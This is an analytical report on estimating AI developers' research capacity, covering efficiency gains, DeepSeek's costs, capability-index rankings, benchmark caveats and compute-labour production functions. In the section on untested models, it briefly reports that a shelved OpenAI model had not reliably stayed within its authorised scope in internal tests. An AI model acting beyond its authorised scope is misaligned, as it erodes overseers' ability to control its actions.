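The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improving two- to sixfold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Its estimates ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, and it calls the method "quite unreliable" because of that spread. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured the effects of particular technical changes and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over about a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in the 2024 study.

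| Source | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.3 times, converted from its ten-year total |
| The 2024 study | 2–6 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.4 times, converted from 7.5 times in about 20 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2–400 times, with a median of about 10 |

The two ten-year totals differ widely because small differences in a yearly rate compound over a decade. A total of 22,000-fold is only 2.7-fold a year.

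Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the decade's gain to replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only about 20-fold. An analyst who measures progress on small models can therefore badly underestimate it for large ones.

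Estimates also differ in what they count as efficiency. Some include only the network and the training method, while others also include better data and learning from larger models. Minitron shows how much the definition can matter.

Progress may also be uneven. Mertens and colleagues found that the whole 7.5-fold gain came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Progress may have paused, or the best new ideas may have gone into the reasoning models that the study left out. Either way, an analyst who applied the average yearly rate to the next six months could be far wrong.

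### What did DeepSeek's $5.6 million buy?

DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says that training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower connections for export to China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the run lasted just under two months.

The report also stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure left out salaries and the cost of any other chips DeepSeek owned. Many readers still took it for the cost of building a leading AI model, and Mint's *DeepSeek is back* recalls a trillion-dollar stock-market fall in early 2025.

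Comparing final runs gives a fairer picture. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost $62 million at the same rent. That is 11 times the cost of V3's run, close to the 11.5-fold difference in operations. OpenAI's reported 2024 cloud bill of $6.8 billion also covered experiments, other models and serving customers, so comparing it with V3's run would make OpenAI seem to be spending over 1,200 times as much for a similar result.

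DeepSeek had far more resources than one training run used. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers. Roughly 20,000 of the chips were H100s or H800s. If the rest were H20s, which have about 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed, the total was around 25,000 H100e, and V3's final run used about 8% of that. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the time, over eight times as much, so DeepSeek was small for what it achieved. But SemiAnalysis had no access to DeepSeek's records, and its estimate could be well off.

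Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that V3 was roughly what one should expect, because it came close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older and the cost of a given level of performance had been falling about fourfold a year. Amodei runs a rival company and was arguing for export controls on chips to China, but he is right that anyone comparing a new model with an older one has to subtract the progress that everyone made in the meantime.

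By late 2026, DeepSeek was still behind the leaders, though the size of the gap depended on the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated V4 Pro in April and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reports that V4.1-Flash scored 40 on Artificial Analysis's index in September. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53 and 58 that autumn. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, V4.1-Flash scored 36.8 without tools and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3. When both could search and run code, each scored about 64.

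DeepSeek may be preparing to release a stronger model, V4.1 Pro. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reports that DeepSeek began limited testing in early November, and that one software developer found it solved 32 of his 50 private tasks, up from 24. This is weak evidence, and DeepSeek's (2026) release list still didn't include the model on 10 November.

DeepSeek's clearest advantage is in serving customers cheaply. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, whereas V4 Pro uses about 49 billion. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) reports that early outside tests showed good value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence. DeepSeek credits the model's results partly to larger-scale reinforcement learning, which uses more compute, so the low price doesn't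 show that training was cheap.

DeepSeek, too, still needs chips despite its efficiency. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that it raised about 150 billion yuan (roughly $22 billion) from outside investors in 2026, and that most of this will pay for data centres and chips. In mid-November it limited free use because it was short of compute. It reportedly wants a one-gigawatt data centre in Inner Mongolia by early 2028. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the data centre would cost more than DeepSeek raised in 2026, though building in China may be cheaper.

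### How quickly do techniques spread?

A project keeps an efficiency advantage only until others learn how it works. Rivals can read its papers, download its models, hire its researchers or train on its models' outputs. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for them to work out how.

OpenAI's secrecy about its reasoning models protected its lead for only a few months. It released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released R1-Lite, its own early reasoning model, ten weeks later, and the full R1 in January 2025, just over four months after o1. DeepSeek may have started work before September, so it didn't necessarily learn the technique from OpenAI.

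Open publication makes copying easier. DeepSeek published its R1 model and the method used to train it. Moonshot, a Chinese rival, built Kimi K2 in 2025 on a design close to that of DeepSeek's V3. More recently, 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that DeepSeek released the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei chips.

The gap between leading and following models gives a rough idea of how far techniques have spread. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. It also finds that the best downloadable models have trailed closed ones by about four months since January 2026, or by 6–7 months on tests of hacking ability.

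An analyst can turn such a gap into an estimate of relative efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. With efficiency gains of two- to sixfold a year, effective compute grows 10- to 30-fold a year. A follower seven months behind therefore has between a seventh and a quarter of the leader's effective compute. If it trained its model with a fifth of the leader's compute, its *A* is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the leader's, so the two are about equally efficient. If it used a twentieth, it is about three to five times as efficient as the leader. Learning from a rival's outputs or preparing specially for the tests can make the follower look more efficient than it is.

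This calculation requires the compute behind each model, which the leading projects no longer publish. A test score measures only effective compute, the product of *A* and *C*. If an outsider overestimates *C* by a factor of ten, they will underestimate *A* by the same factor, and benchmark scores can't be used to detect the mistake. The Hugging Face leaderboard that supplied most of the data for the "secret sauce" study also closed in March 2025. New studies of this kind will have to rely more on open models, which may not be typical of the frontier.

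Secrecy also changes what the estimates mean. If OpenAI finds a better training method and keeps it secret, a study like that of Mertens and colleagues would count it as OpenAI's own advantage until rivals work it out, and as shared progress after that. A method that OpenAI has used only in unreleased models would not appear in the data, even if it added a great deal to OpenAI's capacity.

Estimates of a project's chips can at least limit the error. OpenAI had roughly 870,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025. If it used half of them for one three-month training run, at 35% of their rated speed, the run would take about 2.4 × 10^27 operations. If a standard developer would need 10^28 operations to match the resulting model's performance, OpenAI's *A* would be at least 4. It would be 40 if the run had used a tenth as much compute, and an outsider couldn't tell from the model's scores which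 case was true.

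## What do a project's results say about its capacity?

An outsider who can't measure a project's chips, staff, management and methods separately can look at what they have produced together. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggested "performance to date" as one thing that could help future work assess capacity. In their own survey, they had already considered AGI accomplishments, among other things, when judging a project's size. A strong model is evidence that a project's resources work well in combination. However, a released model reflects the capacity a project had while building it, which may differ from its capacity now.

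### From many benchmarks to one score

A benchmark can't separate the best models once they all score close to 100%, and its replacement may be so hard that older models all score near zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. It uses a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different exams. The method gives each model one number for its capability, much like a chess rating, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty.

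The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores change as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI as examples. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

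Epoch chooses the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores at once. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A score has meaning only in comparison with other scores, and a 10-point gap should represent the same difference anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a model completing tasks twice as long, measured by how long they take a person.

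The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses only benchmark scores, not compute, money or release dates, so an error in counting a project's chips can't affect it. This makes it a useful check on estimates of the project's inputs.

The ECI inherits the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can prepare their models for popular tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do this more than other developers. Developers may also publish only their best scores, so Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field.

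### Which developers have the best models?

Epoch AI gives these as the best scores of eight developers, for models released up to 2 August 2026:

| Developer | Best ECI (90% interval) | Model and release date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 |
| OpenAI | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 |
| Moonshot | 157.3 (154.7–159.7) | Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 |
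| Alibaba | 156.4 (154.6–158.3) | Qwen 3.8 Max, 2 August 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 154.4 (152.2–156.1) | V4 Flash 0731, 31 July 2026 |
| Meta | 154.3 (152.1–156.6) | Muse Spark 1.1, 9 July 2026 |
| SpaceXAI | 153.9 (152.4–155.9) | Grok 4.5, 8 July 2026 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were clearly ahead of the last five developers, but the scores don't reliably rank developers within each group. Google and SpaceXAI are less than one point apart, and each score is uncertain by about two points either way.

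The top of the table is out of date, because Epoch AI later gave GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, a score of 167. The best comparison for November is Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports scores of 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Google, which had fallen behind by the summer, had apparently closed much of the gap.

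These scores aren't comparable with Meta's 56 in October, because the index has changed since then. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 53 points, level with Claude Fable 5.1. On the November version, the same model scores about 57. An analyst who compared the 53 with GPT-6.2 Astra's 62 would see a nine-point improvement, but about four of those points come from the change in the index.

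Leads have also become short. GPT-4 had the highest ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI finds that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

### Level and rate of improvement

A project's latest score gives only the level it has reached, so an analyst should also look at how fast its scores are rising. OpenAI and Anthropic had very different years:

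| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI in early August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 144.4 (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Best ECI in early August 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Gain | 11.7 | 18.0 |

The best score in the field has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Anthropic began the year nearly five months behind OpenAI, but by the end they were level. Someone who looked only at the final scores would miss that Anthropic had improved faster.

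But the measured rate depends heavily on the dates. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.8, at 157.7. Anthropic's gain since the previous August was 13.3 points, barely more than OpenAI's. Claude Fable 5 came out eight days later and accounts for most of the difference in the table. GPT-6 Astra then raised OpenAI's gain since GPT-5 to 17 points.

Past rates would also have been a poor forecast. In the year to August 2025, OpenAI gained 21 points and Anthropic gained 14. If both had continued at those rates, OpenAI would have been 12 points ahead a year later.

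Fast improvement by a project that is far behind is weaker evidence of capacity than the same improvement by a leading project, because a follower can adopt methods that others have already tested. Meta gained 21 points in the year to August 2026, more than OpenAI or Anthropic, but it started further behind, with Llama 4.

### Models that outsiders can't test

A project's best model may never appear in a public ranking. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Two weeks later, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored three points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI had already built a newer model by then, but the scores made it look as if Meta had overtaken the company. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which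 scored about five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same version of the index.

OpenAI has also published mathematics from a model it hasn't released. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the release included 722 manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence that OpenAI has a model with unusual mathematical ability, but they don't show how good it is at anything else, how much compute it used or how often it failed.

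Anthropic also didn't release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate it as a result.

Developers don't regularly report how long they use a model internally before releasing it, but a few dates are known. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023. The delay for GPT-6 Astra may have been much shorter. OpenAI was discussing the model's risks by 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before it began the release on 3 September. Willison suspects that OpenAI's employees received a new model in late July. If that model was GPT-6 Astra, they had it for five or six weeks before the release.

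At 14 ECI points a year, a six-week delay hides about 1.6 points of progress, which is less than the uncertainty in most scores. A seven-month delay hides about 8. Delays distort a ranking most when they differ between developers. If one developer waited seven months and another waited six weeks, the first would look 6 or 7 points worse relative to the second than it really was, which is more than the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025.

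A developer's methods can also improve without raising its best public score, so an analyst who looks only at each developer's best model can miss progress. Google's best ECI didn't rise between February and August 2026, but in May, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from Google's smaller and cheaper line, scored 154.4, practically the same as the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro had in February.

### The same model under different conditions

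Test scores depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tasks, manages what it remembers and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules a model must work out for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness. It scored 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9% score in its opening paragraph.

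Under the ECI formula, scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on a benchmark with the slope of the original ARC-AGI, 0.21, would imply capabilities about 30 points apart, which is more than two years of progress at the recent pace. Such a difference on one benchmark would change a model's ECI by much less, because the index also uses the model's results on other benchmarks.

The standard harness is fairer for comparing developers, since every model gets the same software. But the higher score is also relevant to capacity, because OpenAI's engineers built the features that raised it and OpenAI can use them in its own research.

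Safety filters also complicate benchmark scores. When Claude Fable 5's filters flagged a request from an outside tester, the model refused to answer. Testers could count this as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis recorded such a switch on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index. The resulting score fairly measures what customers get, but it partly reflects Opus 4.8's abilities as well as Fable 5's.

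OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 shows how much a reported lead can depend on which tasks are counted. OpenAI reported that Astra was 5.5 percentage points ahead on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model had answered. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, counting the other nine as complete failures would increase Astra's lead to about 9 points, and counting them as complete successes would reduce it to about 2.

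The models also ran at different settings for how long they reason, with Fable at its maximum and Astra at "xhigh". On the Intelligence Index, where both ran at their highest settings, Fable was three points ahead. OpenAI's result may be accurate, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's model is better overall.

### Learning from a rival's model

A project can improve its own model by training it on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 compares two ways of improving the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. The model reached 47% on a set of competition mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, and about 73% with training on answers generated by R1.

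DeepSeek built R1 itself, so the better result did reflect its own capacity. A project that used a rival's model as the teacher could get a similar improvement without being able to build the teacher. Its results would overstate how fast it could progress alone.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much of a score comes from distillation, because developers don't publish full details of their training data. However, outsiders can check whether a project has ever led. Copying can bring a project close to the best available model, but it can't easily explain how a project took the lead. A project that always trails by a few months may be copying, or it may have less compute.

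### Results that lag behind resources

Meta's best ECI score stayed at 133.0 from April 2025 until April 2026, when it released Muse Spark, which scored 152.6. Meta had begun to rebuild its laboratory about ten months earlier, but its new researchers, methods and chips had no effect on its ECI until that release.

A new project has no results, so an analyst who relies on results has no basis for estimating its capacity. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, didn't appear in Epoch's list until July 2026. One of its first two models scored 150.2, about what GPT-5 had scored eleven months earlier.

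### Should forecasters use results or inputs?

Epoch's scores can be used to test how stable a ranking by results is. The table below compares rankings of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI by their best ECI at the start of every third month, from February 2025 to August 2026. It shows how many of the ten pairs of developers were in the same order in a later ranking.

| Time between rankings | Pairs in the same order |
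|---|---|
| 3 months | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| 6 months | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| 12 months | 23 of 30 (77%) |

Results are therefore a good guide to the projects' order a few months later. The 12-month figure is less reliable because it comes from only three overlapping comparisons with very different outcomes. All ten pairs kept their order from February 2025 to February 2026, but only five did from August 2025 to August 2026, which is no better than chance. Some of the changes are also too small to be meaningful, and Epoch has recalculated the older scores since the models came out.

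Inputs haven't clearly predicted later scores better than earlier scores have. Epoch's compute estimates for the end of 2024 correctly ordered 7 of the 10 pairs of companies by their scores a year later, while the scores from the end of 2024 correctly ordered all 10. From the end of 2025 to August 2026, compute correctly ordered 8 pairs and scores 7. Compute did better than scores in this second period because it put Meta ahead of SpaceXAI. Meta's best model was 14 points behind SpaceXAI's at the end of 2025, but the two companies were practically level by August.

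Two comparisons can't settle which method is better. The main argument for using inputs to look a year or more ahead is that information about them is available earlier than results. Anthropic orders compute so far ahead that its contracts in late 2026 already provide some information about the compute it will have in late 2027, but nobody can yet test the models it will train with that compute. For the next few months, results are more useful, because a project's next model will probably come from much the same people, code and data as its last one.

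Fitzgerald and colleagues raised the possibility that a small, underfunded group gets lucky and builds AGI first. Neither method would help much in that case, because the group would have few resources to count and might have no impressive results until it succeeded.

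## How do the factors combine into one measure of capacity?

An analyst who has estimated a project's compute, staff and efficiency still has to decide what they add up to. Economists have the same problem with factories, and they solve it with a *production function*, a formula that gives the output from the inputs. Kenneth Arrow, Robert Solow and two colleagues published a widely used one in 1961. For an AGI project, it looks like this:

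capacity = *A* × (½*K*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

*K* is the compute the project uses for research, and *L* is its research labour. Both are measured relative to a reference project, so *K* = 2 means twice that project's research compute. *A* is efficiency, or how much progress the project gets from its compute and labour through good management and technique. Compute and labour have equal weight. Money has no separate symbol because it is counted in *K* and *L* once the project has spent it on chips or people.

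The exponent *r* equals (*s* − 1)/*s*, where *s* is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its compute per researcher by *s*%. When *s* is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and extra chips are of little use without people to design experiments for them. When *s* is above 1, they are substitutes, and a project short of chips can largely make up for it by choosing its experiments more carefully. When *s* is exactly 1, *r* is zero and the formula is undefined, but its result approaches *A* × √(*KL*) as *s* approaches 1.

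### Two projects and one unknown

Suppose project 1 has *K* = 4 and *L* = 1, project 2 has *K* = 2 and *L* = 2, and *A* is 1 for both. If *s* is 0.5, *r* is −1. For project 1, the bracket is ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1, or 0.625, which gives 1.6 when raised to the power of −1.

| Elasticity *s* | Project 1 | Project 2 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | Project 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2 | Project 1 |

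The analyst in this example can't say which project has more capacity, even with exact figures for both projects' compute and labour, which no outsider has.

A modest difference in efficiency reverses the order again. With *s* = 2, an *A* of 1.2 raises project 2's score to 2.4, which puts it ahead of project 1. With *s* = 0.5, project 1 needs an *A* of just over 1.25 to overtake project 2. Outsiders can't measure *A* nearly that well. Mertens and colleagues' results put DeepSeek's compute efficiency at between half and seven times Meta's, depending on the models compared. Those figures multiply *K* alone, so an analyst can't use them directly as *A*. With *s* = 1, for example, getting four times as much out of every chip only doubles capacity.

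### Estimating *s* from public data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the first attempt to estimate *s* for leading AI developers. Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI could rapidly speed up its own development without more chips, which also depends on *s*.

They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, though the years they list add up to 25. For each, they estimated staff numbers, the average wage, the amount of research compute and its rental price. They then looked at how compute per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute, the slope of that relationship on logarithmic scales is *s*.

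The estimate of *s* depends on how research compute is measured. The raw-compute version counts arithmetic operations and gives an *s* of 2.58, which means that compute and labour are strong substitutes. The frontier-experiment version divides research compute by the compute used to train the company's models, to get the number of nearly full-sized experiments the company could run. This version gives an *s* of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An *s* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

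Both versions start from the same history, in which labs spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on staff. The price of an arithmetic operation fell sharply relative to wages, so by that measure labs were using compute to replace staff as it got cheaper. But models grew faster than prices fell, so a full-sized experiment became more expensive. Labs still spent a larger share on compute, so by this measure they evidently couldn't replace it with staff.

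Whitfill and Wu also repeated the estimates with different data:

| Data | *s*, raw compute | *s*, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards (16) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| A different way of pricing compute (27) | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. This isn't quite right, since 0.89 is below 1 and would make compute and labour weak complements even in the raw-compute version.

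In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson argues that the choice between the two versions depends mainly on whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a lab can test ideas with little compute, and the raw-compute version is the better guide. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that, like the transformer, help more at larger scales. This favours the frontier-experiment version. Whitfill and Wu also note that accounting for model size completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

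### Weaknesses of the estimate

The compute data are the weakest part. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, which put the ratio of OpenAI's research compute to its training compute in 2024 at 1 to 3, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The calculated number of frontier experiments is therefore the same for every company and year, so the version meant to measure the effect of experiments uses data in which their number never changes.

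The ratio also looks wrong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, and 12.3% of Zhipu's and 22.6% of MiniMax's in slightly later periods. The rest of that compute therefore cost between 3 and 9 times as much as the final runs, whereas the earlier paper assumed it cost a third as much. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of training. A constant error wouldn't bias *s*, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed constant for ten years.

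The staff figures include everyone from researchers to salespeople, and many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and salary websites. The method also assumes that companies can buy as many chips and hire as many researchers as they want at the going price. But Anthropic was short of chips in 2026 despite having plenty of cash. If such shortages were common before 2025, the mix of compute and people partly reflects what companies could get rather than what worked best.

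In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They offer no new estimate of *s* but suggest how AI companies could produce one. The best way would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, but this is expensive. A cheaper way is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

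The managers' estimates would need to be very precise. In the formula, if a project with *K* = 1 and *L* = 1 doubles its researchers, its capacity rises by 33% if *s* is 0.5 and by 46% if *s* is 2, and few managers could distinguish the two. Asking about a tenfold increase in researchers would work better, because capacity would rise 1.8-fold if *s* is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if *s* is 2, but no manager has experienced such a change.

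Estimates from other industries don't settle the matter. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 to 0.7 between capital and labour in the United States, but notes that this figure isn't about AI. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, found that in Europe, information technology and intellectual property together are substitutes for labour, while traditional capital is a complement. A data centre full of chips has something in common with both kinds of capital, so it's unclear which result applies.

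It's also doubtful that a single *s* applies to every mix of inputs. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with as much compute as a normal AI lab but a fifth as many employees, each working 50 times more slowly. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a lab with a vastly larger and faster workforce to make much more. If a worker who is 50 times slower counts as a fiftieth of a worker, the formula with *s* = 0.5 implies that cutting labour 250-fold divides capacity by about 125, but raising it 250-fold doesn't quite double capacity. For both to be true, today's labs would have to be just at the point where extra labour stops helping. They may be, because labs choose how many people to hire for the chips they have.

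Small changes in *s* also have large effects at the extremes. With *s* = 0.5, unlimited labour can only double the capacity of a project that starts with *K* = 1 and *L* = 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses an assumed *r* of −0.2, which corresponds to an *s* of 0.83 and raises the limit to about 30-fold. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* considers a different kind of formula, whose most important unknown can't yet be measured either.

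### Can talent replace compute?

The uncertainty about *s* matters most for projects with an unusual mix of inputs, such as the smaller Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Suppose a rival has *K* = 1 and *L* = 1, and a project with a tenth of the rival's compute tries to match its capacity by using more researchers. The project needs 2.8 times as many researchers as the rival if *s* is 2, and ten times as many if *s* is 1. If *s* is 0.5, no number of researchers is enough.

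Epoch AI doubts that such projects have an advantage in talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising way to catch up, and guesses that it cuts the compute needed by a factor of several, but less than ten.

### What the formula leaves out

A project below a certain size can't do a frontier training run, but the formula has no such threshold. A little less compute always means a little less capacity, and with *s* = 2, a project with four units of labour and no compute has a capacity of 1. Training for longer can make up for having fewer chips only up to a point, because better chips and methods keep arriving. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile. At 35% of rated speed, a run of 10^27 operations in nine months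 takes about 61,000 H100e. DeepSeek and its parent may have had roughly 25,000 H100e in early 2025, enough for only 4 × 10^26 operations in that time. A project just below the threshold could still make progress on smaller models, but it would have to rent more chips or improve its methods before it could do a frontier run.

*K* must also exclude the chips that serve customers. If project 1 in the example used half of its compute for customers, its *K* would be 2, and it would score between 1.3 and 1.5 for all three values of *s*. Project 2 would then be ahead in every case if all of its own compute went to research. Since a project can move chips from customers to research, an analyst should calculate its capacity both for the current division and for the largest research share it could sustain.

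AI agents cause a deeper problem because they turn compute into labour. Suppose one unit of compute can run enough agents to do one unit of research labour. Project 1 could then move 1.5 units of compute to agents, giving it *K* = 2.5 and *L* = 2.5. It would score 2.5 whatever *s* is, ahead of project 2, which already has a balanced mix and gains nothing from the exchange. But if a unit of compute provides only a tenth of a unit of labour, then with *s* = 0.5 even the best division of compute between agents and other uses raises project 1's score only from 1.6 to 1.62.

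Outsiders therefore need to know how much useful research agents do per chip, and how many chips each project gives them. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of their research budgets companies spend on running models. They quote an OpenAI statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, outsiders can't tell whether it rose from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The theory is also incomplete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models compute as a source of AI labour but omits its use in experiments, and leaves the division of compute among all its roles to future research.

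Ideas from outside the project are missing too. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that data on AI companies' own staff and compute don't cover the academic research these companies build on. In the formula, a project that is good at using other people's ideas has a higher *A*.

### Weights and composite indices

A composite index has the same problems. It is usually a weighted sum of the scores for each factor, which amounts to assuming that *s* is infinite, so that enough compute can make up for having no researchers. Project 1 would score 2.5 and project 2 would score 2. The United Nations' Human Development Index used to average scores for health, education and income, which let a high score in one fully make up for a low score in another. To prevent this, the UN switched in 2010 to multiplying the three scores together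 and taking the cube root.

Equal weights aren't neutral either, because the ranking they produce depends on the units. Suppose the analyst chooses a reference project with four times as much compute. Project 1 now has *K* = 1 and *L* = 1, and project 2 has *K* = 0.5 and *L* = 2. With *s* = 0.5, project 1 is ahead by 1 to 0.8, and with *s* = 2, project 2 is ahead by 1.125 to 1. Both rankings have reversed, although neither project has changed. The reason is that project 1 looked short of people in the original units, whereas project 2 looks short of compute in the new ones.

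Basing the weights on spending is less arbitrary. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company adds 1% more of that input. But published figures for compute's share differ. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending at a leading lab and use 67%, while OpenAI's reported spending for 2025 gives 42%. With *s* = 1, project 1 scores 2.5 using the 67% weight and 1.8 using the 42% weight, against 2 for project 2. These weights also reflect only managers' beliefs about the value of compute and people, which may be wrong.

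Adding more factors can make an index worse. A separate score for money, for example, would mostly count the chips a second time.

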